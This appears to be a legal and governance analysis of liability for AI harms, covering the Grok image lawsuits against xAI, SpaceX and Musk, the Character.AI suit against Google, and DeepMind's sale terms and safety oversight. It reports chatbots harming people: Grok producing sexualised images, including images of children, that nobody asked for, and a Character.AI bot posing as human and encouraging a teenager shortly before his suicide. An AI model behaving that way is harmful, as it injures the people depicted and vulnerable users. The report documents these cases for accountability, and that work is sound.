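| New Mexico | 1 December 2026 | Musk, SpaceX, SpaceXSI, X.AI Corp., X Corp. and X Payments | Six claims, including consumer protection and public nuisance |

The advocacy groups' suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), concerns AI agents that act outside their developers' control, not sexualised images. It shows that plaintiffs do not always sue the parent. The groups sued the foundation behind OpenAI's operating company, but for Grok they named only the two subsidiaries.

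Asato's case in London's High Court is one of the first anywhere to test liability for the design of an AI system. She argues that the way the company designed and trained Grok enabled it to generate sexualised images of her. According to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), SpaceXSI says in its defence that it removed the images that broke its terms. It says Asato had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the rest because reasonable viewers would recognise them as "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible". On data protection, it says it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts".

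Under the privacy argument, the more absurd an image was, the better protected the company would be, even if the image was humiliating. The argument about prompts depends on a disputed fact. Asato says the company admits that it rewrote users' requests to add its own graphic details and published the results from an account it controls. If so, the users supplied only part of the instructions that produced the images.

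Asato also wants the court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making manipulated images of her. Limited liability does not prevent such an order, because the court only has to bind the company that runs the model. SpaceXSI says she is not entitled to the order.

The company has also sued at least two people in the United States whom it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. When Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York, xAI responded by suing her in Texas. It argues that its terms of service require her to sue there, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. That argument can work only against people who have accepted the terms, which excludes someone who has never used X or Grok but whose photograph another person uploaded.

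### Reaching Musk and the parent company

New Mexico's complaint goes furthest because it names Musk personally. According to Faisal (2026), in *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children*, the state alleges that xAI and Musk received many warnings from staff, testers and users that Grok tended to make such images even when nobody had asked for them, and that management dismissed the warnings. Vikram (2026), in *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images*, quotes the state's allegation that some of the material depicts real children who live in New Mexico. No court has tested these allegations.

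The allegation about warnings suggests that the state wants to hold Musk liable for what he did himself. Limited liability protects him as a shareholder from the companies' debts, but not from liability for wrongs he personally commits or directs as an executive. New Mexico would therefore not have to pierce the corporate veil to hold him liable, but it would have to prove what he knew and decided.

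The case against SpaceX looks harder. The images in the published estimate all appeared before 2 February, while SpaceX did not yet own xAI, and the merger left xAI, as a subsidiary, responsible for them. To make SpaceX pay, the states must either pierce the corporate veil or show that SpaceX took part in running Grok after the purchase.

In February, Reuters described a structure that let xAI run its operations independently. In its June prospectus, however, SpaceX told investors that it had taken "significant steps" to integrate xAI into its corporate structure, including putting in place a management team and controls, and that many of these steps were unfinished. A plaintiff taking the second route could cite this as evidence that SpaceX was involved in how its subsidiary operated.

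SpaceX's prospectus defines "we" to include its subsidiaries, so a sentence about what "we" did may describe xAI's own managers and is not conclusive evidence that SpaceX itself acted. Under the Supreme Court's Bestfoods decision, courts also presume that people who hold posts at both a parent and its subsidiary are acting for the subsidiary when they run its business. On that presumption, a decision by Musk to loosen Grok's filters would count as xAI's, even though he is also SpaceX's chief executive. It may therefore be easier to hold Musk liable than to hold SpaceX liable.

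The states' consumer protection claims are another possibility because they concern misleading statements about safeguards. Virginia says X made false or misleading statements in January about changes to Grok. SpaceX may argue that it did not make those statements, which came before the sale. GM made that argument successfully in the Cruise litigation. Any statements SpaceX itself made about Grok's safety after February would help the states more.

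For now the shield may matter less than it seems. If xAI was worth $250 billion in February, it could pay most imaginable judgments over the images. But SpaceX says its AI business has made significant operating losses since it began and needs large amounts of new capital, so a subsidiary facing a much larger claim might depend on its parent's willingness to keep funding it. Insurance may not cover the shortfall, because SpaceX also says it carries less insurance than many other companies, and in some cases none.

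### European fines and the parent's revenue

European regulators can count the parent's revenue even when they fine only the subsidiary. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) caps its largest fines for companies at 4% of an "undertaking's" worldwide annual turnover. In Deutsche Wohnen (2023) and ILVA (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that an undertaking means the whole economic unit, which would normally include a parent that owns all of a subsidiary's shares. The Digital Services Act, which regulates large platforms such as X, caps fines at 6% of the "provider's" turnover, so it is less clear that the parent's revenue counts.

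SpaceX's 2025 revenue, including xAI and X, was $18.67 billion, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). On that figure, the GDPR cap on fines would be about $747 million. The Digital Services Act cap would be about $1.1 billion if it covers the whole group. The size of an actual fine depends on how serious the breach was.

The date of the purchase could lower the caps on fines. In a 2014 cartel case involving the zip maker YKK, the Court of Justice held that, for the period before a parent bought the offending company, the cap depends on the offending company's own turnover. SpaceX could use this reasoning for images from December and January if the courts extend it to data protection and platform law. A regulator might answer that Musk controlled both companies throughout, so they already formed one economic unit. SpaceX's accounts treat the two companies as having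 been "under common control", although accounting rules and EU law use different tests.

Besides the risk of fines in Europe, SpaceX warned that it could lose access to some markets because of the investigations and gave an Irish inquiry as an example, according to AllMind AI's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market*.

### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX's accounts show $530 million set aside for possible litigation losses as of December 2025, partly because of complaints about Grok's images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. SpaceX did not own xAI then, but the figure appears because SpaceX later restated its past accounts as if the companies had already been combined. In its first quarterly report, in August 2026, the reserve was $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals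 for probable litigation losses* (2026).

Both figures cover the whole group, so they do not show how much SpaceX expects Grok to cost. The decrease could reflect payments, lower estimates or both. The state lawsuits came later. The reserve also does not mean the parent has admitted liability, because a group's accounts normally include its subsidiaries' debts.

SpaceX also told investors that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which apply fewer safety filters, could bring regulatory scrutiny and damage its reputation. Such a warning helps a company defend itself against shareholders who later claim that it hid a risk. It may also help New Mexico's case in Santa Fe, where the state seeks $5,000 for each wilful violation and wants to prove that the defendants knew what the product could do.

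SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained that SpaceX's IPO filing did not mention the departure of xAI's co-founders after the merger, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Paperwork Draws Disclosure Scrutiny* (2026). The group was concerned about the value of xAI's assets, but the departures could also affect containment. SpaceX did warn in general terms about "leadership turnover" and "employee attrition" in its AI business.

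### A chief executive only Class B shareholders can remove

SpaceX is a Texas corporation with two classes of shares. The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten. Musk had 85.1% of the votes before the listing, according to Axios. In the June draft of the prospectus, SpaceX put his voting power after the listing at 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks selling the shares used their option to buy more.

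The share numbers in the draft imply that Musk would own roughly 46% of the company after the listing. If every share had one vote, the other shareholders could outvote him by acting together, but each Class B share has ten votes, so they cannot.

Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which would be five on a board of nine. They keep this right as long as any Class B share exists. Musk holds a majority of the combined votes, so he can elect the remaining directors too.

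Under SpaceX's charter, only a vote of the Class B shareholders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, and he holds more than 90% of the Class B shares. SpaceX's board therefore cannot dismiss him, whereas the board of an ordinary Delaware company could dismiss a founder with super-voting control. The directors could vote to switch off a dangerous Grok feature, but Musk could replace those who voted for it.

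Outside checks on the board are also weak. Because Musk controls the election of directors, Nasdaq's rules exempt SpaceX from having a majority of independent directors and fully independent pay and nominating committees, and the company said it would use some of these exemptions. It also disclosed that some directors and key employees may have conflicts of interest because they work for, or sit on the boards of, Musk's other companies. SpaceX's board could still hire an outside law firm to investigate Musk, just as the boards of Cruise and GM hired one after the robotaxi accident, but it could not replace him even if the firm recommended it.

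Musk could lose control by selling enough of his Class B shares, which usually convert to Class A shares when transferred. Even then, control might pass to another Class B holder rather than to the public. Each conversion also gives the remaining Class B holders a larger share of the vote.

SpaceX defends its dependence on Musk by calling him "a driving force" behind its growth and saying that losing him could significantly disrupt its management and plans. It also argues that his large shareholding gives him an economic incentive to help the company succeed. Some investors agree. Justus Parmar, whose venture capital firm owns SpaceX shares, told Reuters that people were "very willing to buy in" to Musk's future and called his ability to execute world-class.

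The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, has long opposed unequal voting rights and wants companies that go public with such rights to end them within seven years. On this view, founders may deserve protection while they build a company, but shareholders should get a chance to reconsider that protection. SpaceX's Class B rights can last much longer than seven years.

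The incentive argument is also weaker for safety than for profit. Musk loses money when SpaceX's share price falls, so he has good reason to avoid a failed rocket or a lost market. Harm to outsiders affects him less if the cost stays in a subsidiary, and the merger was partly designed to keep such costs there.

### Suing the directors in Texas

Shareholders who cannot vote out a chief executive may still want to bring a derivative suit against directors or officers. A 2025 Texas law lets listed companies require the shareholders bringing such a suit to own a minimum stake of up to 3%, alone or as a group, and SpaceX's bylaws set the minimum at 3%. At the expected listing price of $135 a share, that stake would be worth about $53 billion. By contrast, shareholders need at most $2 million in shares to enforce a listed Delaware public benefit corporation's duty to balance its interests.

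A group that reached the threshold would still have to prove a difficult case. Texas law presumes that directors and officers acted in good faith and on an informed basis. The plaintiffs must rebut such a presumption and prove a breach involving fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. Careless oversight of Grok would not be enough, but a decision to keep distributing images that executives knew to be illegal might be, if proven.

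SpaceX's bylaws also send most shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court and remove the right to a jury. They prohibit class actions like the one GM's investors are pursuing, so SpaceX's shareholders would have to sue individually. SpaceX says these rules cover even claims under federal securities law, which Congress reserved for federal courts, but concedes that its position is untested. If the courts reject that position, the bylaws require arbitration.

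Shareholders also need 3% of the voting shares to put a proposal to a vote. They must hold those shares for six months and canvass investors with at least 67% of the votes, which they cannot do without approaching Musk.

A federal district court has upheld a similar ownership threshold at another Texas corporation, though SpaceX expects there could be further challenges. The bylaws bind only SpaceX's shareholders, so they don't stop Asato or the state attorneys general.

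## Google and Character.AI: hiring the founders and licensing the model

On 2 August 2024 Google hired the two founders of Character.AI, a California chatbot start-up, and licensed the company's language model. It did not buy the company, so it never became a parent company as SpaceX did with xAI. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of using Character.AI's chatbots, sued Google anyway. Her case put much of the deal's history on the public record and produced an early ruling on whether one company can be liable for a chatbot that another runs.

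### What Google paid for

Character.AI's app lets users talk to chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities or characters users invent. Noam Shazeer was its chief executive and Daniel De Freitas its president, according to CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal*. Both returned to Google. Google told Reuters that Shazeer would join Google DeepMind, its AI research laboratory, with "a small number of his colleagues". According to Eulerpool, a financial data site summarising a Financial Times interview, about 30 people moved, or a fifth of the staff.

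The licence was non-exclusive and covered the model as it then stood, but not later versions. Character.AI did not disclose the price, but press reports and Garcia's complaint put the deal at $2.7 billion. Much of that money seems to have gone to shareholders. The Edge Malaysia (2024) cited an unnamed source who said investors would sell their shares at a price that valued the company at $2.5 billion. Shazeer later said in a sworn declaration, attached to *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025) before a US Senate subcommittee, that the company had bought back all its outstanding shares, including his vested ones.

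The buyback left Character.AI with less money to pay anyone with a claim against it. Garcia's son had died in February 2024, but she did not sue until October, more than two months after the deal. The company still had money, enough to operate for at least 18 months according to its interim chief executive and for "multiple years" according to Shazeer's declaration.

That interim chief executive was Dominic Perella, previously the company's general counsel. Most employees stayed, according to a company announcement quoted by VentureBeat. Perella soon largely gave up building large models, according to Capital Brief's *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal* (the $4 billion is in Australian dollars). The company came to rely on open-source models instead. In June 2025 it appointed Karandeep Anand, a former Microsoft and Meta executive, as permanent chief executive. Shazeer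 became a co-leader of Gemini, Google's main AI model.

Shazeer left Character.AI without being dismissed by its board. He said he wanted to do foundational research at a company that could afford it, and that he had also talked to Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Information reported that, before the deal, employees had worried about how the chatbots were affecting children. Shazeer had left by the time the first family sued, so Character.AI's directors never had to decide whether to replace him over the lawsuits.

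### The founders' earlier work at Google

Garcia's case against Google relies on events that began years before the deal. According to her complaint, as summarised by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), Shazeer and De Freitas worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, but encouraged them to stay and keep developing the technology. They left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later.

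The complaint alleges that the founders started Character.AI to get around Google's safety rules while protecting Google's brand, and planned to return later. Shazeer denied this under oath. He said Google's safety policies had nothing to do with his departure and that he did not consider going back until about November 2023. Garcia's lawyers countered with his podcast remarks, including "let's just build this thing and launch as fast as we can". Shazeer may well have left because Google was slow, but if Google was slow partly because of safety, the two accounts differ less than they seem to. The remarks are much weaker evidence that Google and the founders had agreed that they would return.

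In May 2023 Character.AI signed a contract for computing power from Google Cloud, and Google received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. Google gave up the note as part of the 2024 deal.

### Garcia's claims

Garcia sued Character Technologies (the company behind the app), Shazeer and De Freitas personally, Google, and Google's parent, Alphabet, which she later dropped from the suit. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had started using the app in April 2023. The complaint says he became dependent on it within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and gave up basketball. He talked mostly to chatbots playing characters from the television series Game of Thrones, and some of the conversations were sexual. Minutes before his death, one of the chatbots encouraged him to "come home" to it.

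Many of the alleged faults are in the app's design. The app was marketed as suitable from age 12 and did not verify users' ages. Characters stuttered, appeared to type and often insisted that they were real people, and one presented itself as a licensed therapist. Users could not filter out indecent content. In her Senate testimony, Garcia said that the app had no way to alert an adult when her son mentioned suicide. She also said she had not been allowed to see his last messages because the company claimed them as trade secrets.

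Successor liability did not fit the case well, even though the death came five months before Google's deal. Character.AI did not dissolve, its shareholders reportedly received cash rather than Google shares, and Google did not take over the app. Garcia's lawyers therefore argued that Google was liable for its own earlier conduct. According to Insurance Journal, they called Google "instrumental" in designing and developing the product.

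### The ruling of May 2025

The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. On 21 May 2025 the judge dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and let the others continue.

**The app as a product.** Under Florida law, a maker is strictly liable for a defective product, so the plaintiff need not prove carelessness. Character.AI argued that its app was a service. Courts have also generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, for instance when families blamed video games for killings. The judge treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from its design, such as the missing age checks, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it.

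That line will be hard to apply to a chatbot. A missing age check is clearly a design choice, but a character that claims to be human does so in words the model generates. The judge listed human mannerisms among the design complaints and did not have to settle how much of Sewell's harm came from the design and how much from the words. Whether the design was defective and whether it caused his death remained for trial.

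**Google as maker of a component.** A company that supplies a part can be liable for harm from the finished product if the part itself was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it substantially participated in building the part into the product, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm. Google objected that Character.AI contained no proprietary Google parts.

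The judge agreed with Google that it would not have supplied a component if Character.AI had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had published. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app would not have existed without Google's chips and cloud services. Taken as true, these allegations were enough to support the claim that Google had supplied a component.

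It is unclear how much supplying computing power would count toward liability on its own. In *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Law360 reported that Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called it historic that Google could be liable "for supplying the digital infrastructure". If that were enough, many cloud providers with AI customers could face similar claims. A narrower reading is that the component was the technology Google allegedly transferred, and the cloud services showed Google's part in integrating it. On this reading, an ordinary cloud contract would not be enough for liability.

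In a later declaration, Shazeer disputed both parts of the claim. He said the model used his published research but no Google code, data or trade secrets. He also said that until March 2023 the company got the vast majority of its computing power from Microsoft and Oracle. The app had been running for months, and Sewell had already joined, before the Google Cloud contract began. Garcia could answer that Sewell used the app mostly after May 2023, when it was growing fast. A jury would have had to weigh Shazeer's declaration against whatever documents Google produced.

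The **aiding and abetting** claim required proof that Google actually knew of Character.AI's wrongdoing and substantially assisted it. Carelessness would not be enough, and neither would providing routine business services. The judge found actual knowledge plausible because Garcia alleged that Character.AI was built on LaMDA and that Google's internal reports had revealed LaMDA's dangers. On assistance, Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character.AI's needs. The judge distinguished this from Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), in which the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for a terrorist group's use of services open to everyone.

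Knowledge looks like the weaker of the two points. Knowing that an unreleased model had flaws is different from knowing that another company was selling a defective product to children, and a trial would have tested whether Google knew the latter. Garcia's lawyers apparently thought this claim needed more detail, because they added some in their July 2025 complaint, according to MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025).

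The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all the claims because users have a right to receive the chatbot's output. The judge accepted that Character.AI could assert its users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech, and left the question open for later in the case. The defendants had compared chatbots to video game characters without explaining why words assembled by a language model express anything. The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls the analysis "cursory" and says courts have dismissed similar claims against other media for decades.

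Garcia also argued that Google had been unjustly enriched by receiving models trained on users' data, including her son's. The judge rejected this argument because the benefit was indirect, and let the claim proceed only on the allegation that Google had access to the user data itself. On that reasoning, licensing a model does not by itself oblige the licensee to repay the people whose conversations helped train it.

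### Suing the founders personally

Shazeer and De Freitas had a separate defence because neither had enough personal connection with Florida for its courts ordinarily to hear a case against them. Garcia argued that the company was their "alter ego". She had to prove much the same things as for piercing the corporate veil, including that they dominated the company. The judge postponed the decision and gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence.

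Shazeer applied again in August 2025. He pointed to a working board, separate accounts and outside investors, and said he had been only a minority shareholder since the March 2023 funding round. Garcia's lawyers described him as majority shareholder and sole director. Some of the conflict may arise because the two sides were describing different times, since Shazeer said an investor's representative joined the board shortly after that round.

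His lawyers also argued that even if he had founded the company to avoid Google's safety rules, that would not justify piercing the veil, because creating a company to limit liability is lawful and reckless conduct is not the same as abusing the corporate form. Garcia's side answered that it could sue Shazeer for conduct he had personally directed, as New Mexico appears to be doing with Elon Musk over Grok. The two sides were still arguing in December 2025, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, a month before the case settled.

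### The settlement and the missing precedent

The settlement became public on 7 January 2026 and covers Character.AI, both founders and Google, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The defendants also settled suits from families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court filings do not disclose the terms (Associated Press, 2026), so outsiders cannot tell how much Google paid, if anything. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). In February lawyers were still disputing fees. Other families' suits continue, and no court has found a defendant liable in them, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*.

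Other plaintiffs can cite the May 2025 ruling, but no court has to follow it, because binding precedent in the federal system comes from appeals courts. A defendant who fails to get a case dismissed usually has no right to appeal until the case ends. By settling, the defendants gave up the chance of a reversal on appeal and avoided the risk that an appeals court would uphold the ruling. That risk was arguably greatest for Google, because it supplies computing power and AI technology to many other companies. The ruling held only that Google could be liable if Garcia proved her allegations.

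### Competition authorities and the merger question

Regulators were already examining similar deals by Microsoft and Amazon when Google made its own (Cai, 2024, *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal*). In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection AI counted as a merger, because Microsoft had acquired a team and its know-how together with a licence, but cleared it as unlikely to harm competition. The European Commission also regarded the arrangement as a merger in substance, but dropped the matter the same month after EU countries withdrew their requests for a review, following a court judgment that limited such requests. Germany's cartel office concluded in November that Inflection did too little business in Germany for the office to intervene.

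In the United States, Garcia's lawyers told the court in September 2025, citing press reports, that the Justice Department was investigating Google's deal on antitrust grounds. None of these authorities decides who compensates injured people, but the British decision supports the view that hiring a team and licensing its model can move a business from one company to another, even when the contract transfers no shares. A plaintiff could use that reasoning in a successor liability claim, though an American court would not have to accept it.

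### An emptied company or an ordinary licence

Garcia alleges in her complaint that the deal left behind "a shell of a company". Character.AI did lose its founders and part of its research team, and it stopped competing to build large models. Google answers that the two companies are "entirely separate" and that it never created, designed or managed the app. A non-exclusive licence to an existing model is a common commercial contract, and researchers are free to change jobs.

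Calling Character.AI a "shell" seems too strong. About four-fifths of the staff stayed, and the app had about 20 million monthly users. The company could also still change its product. In October 2025, more than a year after the founders left, it barred teenagers from talking to its chatbots (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). That was a bigger restriction than any Garcia's complaint shows the founders imposing. Switching to open-source models also made the founders' knowledge of the original model less important for containment, although the company then relied on models that others had built.

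The financial criticism is harder to answer because the buyback paid the founders and investors before the first family sued, leaving later claimants to seek compensation from what remained in the company, its insurers or Google. A start-up's board could reduce this problem by holding back part of the licence fee for future claims, much as the parties to a company sale use escrow. But neither shareholders nor a licensee that expects to owe nothing would have much reason to ask for that.

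## Google and DeepMind: safety conditions attached to a sale

Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, reportedly asked for safety terms as well as money. Such terms bind the buyer if they are written into the purchase contract, but they are hard to enforce. Normally only the parties to a contract can sue on it, and founders who have been paid in full lose no money when the buyer breaks a safety promise, so damages would be small. The founders would have to ask a court to order the buyer to keep the promise, probably while working for that buyer. After buying a company's shares, the buyer can also rewrite the company's internal rules unless an outsider holds a veto.

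### What the founders reportedly obtained

Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* reported at the time that Google had to create an ethics board as a condition of the deal. In a 2015 interview with the journalist Steven Levy, Hassabis said the terms also ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. His account is first-hand, but neither company has published the contract.

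*DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in the magazine 1843, gives the most specific description of the conditions, though it relies mostly on anonymous sources. One source described an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" that gave an ethics board control of DeepMind's artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, whenever DeepMind created it. Another said all three founders sat on that board. If this is accurate, the founders had obtained a board with much more power than an advisory committee. But the agreement covered a system that did not exist, and somebody would have had to decide that DeepMind had built AGI before the board could take control of it. The agreement apparently gave the board little control over the systems DeepMind was building at the time.

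Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* (2024) describes an ethics board meeting in August 2015 at SpaceX's headquarters, attended by Elon Musk and others. Musk helped found OpenAI, a competitor, a few months later, and the board did not meet again. This may not be the board described in the 1843 article, because it had outside members, whereas the three founders sat on the board in the article. Neither Google nor DeepMind has clarified whether they were the same.

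DeepMind repeatedly refused to give The Guardian details of its ethics and safety board. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the company's silence, arguing that a body meant for long-term issues should be set up well rather than quickly. He also could not think of another small group that had set up such a check on its buyer. His argument is a fair reason to start slowly, but it doesn't justify keeping the membership secret, because outsiders cannot tell when a secret board has stopped meeting.

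### The attempt to become independent

The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. Olson, then at the Wall Street Journal, reported in May 2021 that Google had called off the talks. Her unnamed sources said the founders had considered a structure like those nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. The Verge added that a council of mostly senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's future work. DeepMind's spokesperson confirmed only that the company had "discussed and explored different structures" within Alphabet and said it still had operational autonomy.

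DeepMind had little to bargain with by then. It lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent waived £1.1 billion of its debt that year. An independent DeepMind would have needed another funder willing to bear losses on that scale. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its AI research group, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. After that it was no longer clear which technology counted as DeepMind's under the 2014 terms.

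### Streams: a hospital app changes hands

The health app Streams is a smaller case but much better documented. DeepMind developed it after the sale with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust. The app alerted clinicians when a patient's blood tests suggested acute kidney injury, using a standard National Health Service (NHS) formula rather than AI. Under a September 2015 agreement, the Royal Free supplied identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients, whether or not they had kidney problems. The hospital's contract was with Google UK, although DeepMind did the work. A replacement contract in 2016 named DeepMind.

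In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, found that the Royal Free had broken data protection law. Patients would not reasonably have expected the hospital to use their records to test an app, and the hospital had not told them enough about it. The regulator addressed its finding to the hospital alone. Legally, the Royal Free was the "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, while DeepMind was a "processor" acting on its instructions. The hospital had to sign an undertaking to correct the problems but paid no fine. DeepMind publicly admitted that it had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and its data rules. Newer data protection law puts more duties on processors, but the division of roles still lets a developer build a system and leave its customer to answer for much of how the data is used.

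DeepMind had meanwhile set up a panel of independent reviewers for its health work, chaired by the former MP Julian Huppert. Its members were publicly known, had a budget for investigations and published annual reports. In 2018 they warned that DeepMind's health business could gain excessive monopoly power. In November that year, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google and that the panel would end. The panel was better designed than the ethics board in almost every respect, but DeepMind had created it voluntarily and could close it.

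Critics accused DeepMind of breaking its promise never to connect patient data to Google's accounts, products or services. DeepMind replied that the records would stay under the hospitals' control and separate from Google's other data. DeepMind may well have kept that promise, since moving the Streams team to Google did not by itself merge the databases. But patients had also heard that DeepMind operated independently of Google, which was no longer true for Streams.

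The hospitals had more say than the reviewers because they had contracts. Each had to agree to new terms with Google before the service could move, and one, Yeovil District Hospital, did not continue. Google announced in 2021 that it would retire the app.

Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, sued Google UK and DeepMind Technologies for misuse of private information on behalf of the roughly 1.6 million people whose records the hospital had transferred. He used a procedure that lets one person represent everyone with the same interest without asking each to join. The court therefore had to ignore individual circumstances and ask whether even the person with the weakest case had a viable claim. Some patients had made only brief visits that revealed little about their health, and some had discussed their treatment publicly. The High Court struck out the claim in May 2023, and the Court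 of Appeal dismissed Prismall's appeal in December 2024.

Neither court decided that the companies had handled the data lawfully. Patients can in principle still sue individually, subject to time limits, but few would spend the money for what would probably be a small award. No court or regulator held Google or DeepMind liable for the transfer.

### Who oversees safety at Google DeepMind now

Google DeepMind has had no chief executive since August 2026. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis announced that Koray Kavukcuoglu would lead it as senior vice president and report to Pichai, who runs both Google and Alphabet. Hassabis became Google DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. They described his new role as strategy and advice and did not mention any power to stop a release.

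*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) quotes unnamed engineers who saw the change as a further loss of independence. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was moving to California and said the laboratory would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Either way, Pichai can now replace the laboratory's head as he could any other senior manager.

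Several internal bodies review safety. The table combines Google's *Progress Report* (2026) with Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, a web page that described its councils as they were before the reshuffle.

| Body | Members or leaders | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Not public | Approves model releases |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim and Helen King | Checks projects against Google's AI Principles and advises teams |
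| AGI Safety Council | Led by Shane Legg | Works on extreme risks from future AGI |
| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and Alphabet directors | Makes recommendations to the board and management |

These bodies work alongside Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for severe risks. The framework defines Critical Capability Levels, which are abilities that could lead to severe harm without safeguards, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. Staff test a new model against these levels before its first general release. If it has reached one, they must write a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The model can then be released only if "the appropriate governance function" agrees.

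The framework does not identify that function. It is presumably the Launch Review forum, but Google has not published who sits on the forum or who could overrule it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research group GovAI, welcomes the latest version's earlier risk thresholds and stronger security but criticises the framework for not explaining who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

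When Google judges the risk of misuse, it can also consider whether competitors have already released similarly capable models with few safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

In September 2026 Google gave only a restricted group access to its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, because of safety concerns, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). So the internal process, or the executives above it, can delay a commercially valuable product. Outsiders cannot tell whether a safety body could have insisted on the restriction if Pichai had disagreed.

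### Alphabet's board and its two largest voters

Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* state that the board chooses the chief executive. The board could dismiss Pichai over safety, and he has no founder's block of votes to use in retaliation. But Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, are both directors, and together they control 52.7% of the votes through super-voting shares, enough to decide who sits on the board. Brin has also returned to work on Gemini, so he is helping to build models whose safety the board oversees. An unnamed engineer quoted by Nolan called him "incredibly hands-on".

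Alphabet's (2026) proxy statement, the document it sends to shareholders before a vote, listed ten board nominees, none of them a DeepMind founder. The directors on the AGI Futures Council do have a regular way to hear about AI risks, but the council only makes recommendations.

Shareholders have asked for firmer oversight. SHARE (2026), a Canadian association for responsible investment, campaigned for a proposal to write AI oversight into the formal duties of the audit committee of Alphabet's board. The proposal failed in June 2026, as did the other nine shareholder proposals on the ballot. An earlier proposal, published in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, asked Alphabet to move to one vote per share within about seven years. Page and Brin can defeat any such proposal as long as they vote together.

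### The limit on military use

In 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, Google publicly pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025. Hassabis, who had described the military ban as a condition of DeepMind's sale, co-wrote the post announcing the new principles. The post argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

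In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. According to Nolan, more than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, a member of DeepMind's AI safety team, resigned over the deal, and in May London staff sought to form a union. Google has not cancelled the contract. It declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through a conciliation service.

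Whether any of this breaches the 2014 terms depends on their unpublished wording, and in particular on whether a ban covering "DeepMind's" technology extends to Gemini, which the merged laboratory built. The parties to a contract can also change it by agreement, so if the founders had the right to enforce the ban and later agreed to drop it, employees and the public would probably have no legal ground to object.

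### Why the terms were weak

Secrecy made the terms even harder to enforce. Google's 2018 pledge had no more legal force than the reported sale terms, and perhaps less, but journalists noticed when Google removed it in 2025 because anyone could compare the old and new texts. The ethics board could stop meeting without any announcement. Publishing the sale terms would have made abandoning them embarrassing, although the pledge's removal suggests that Google would have accepted some embarrassment.

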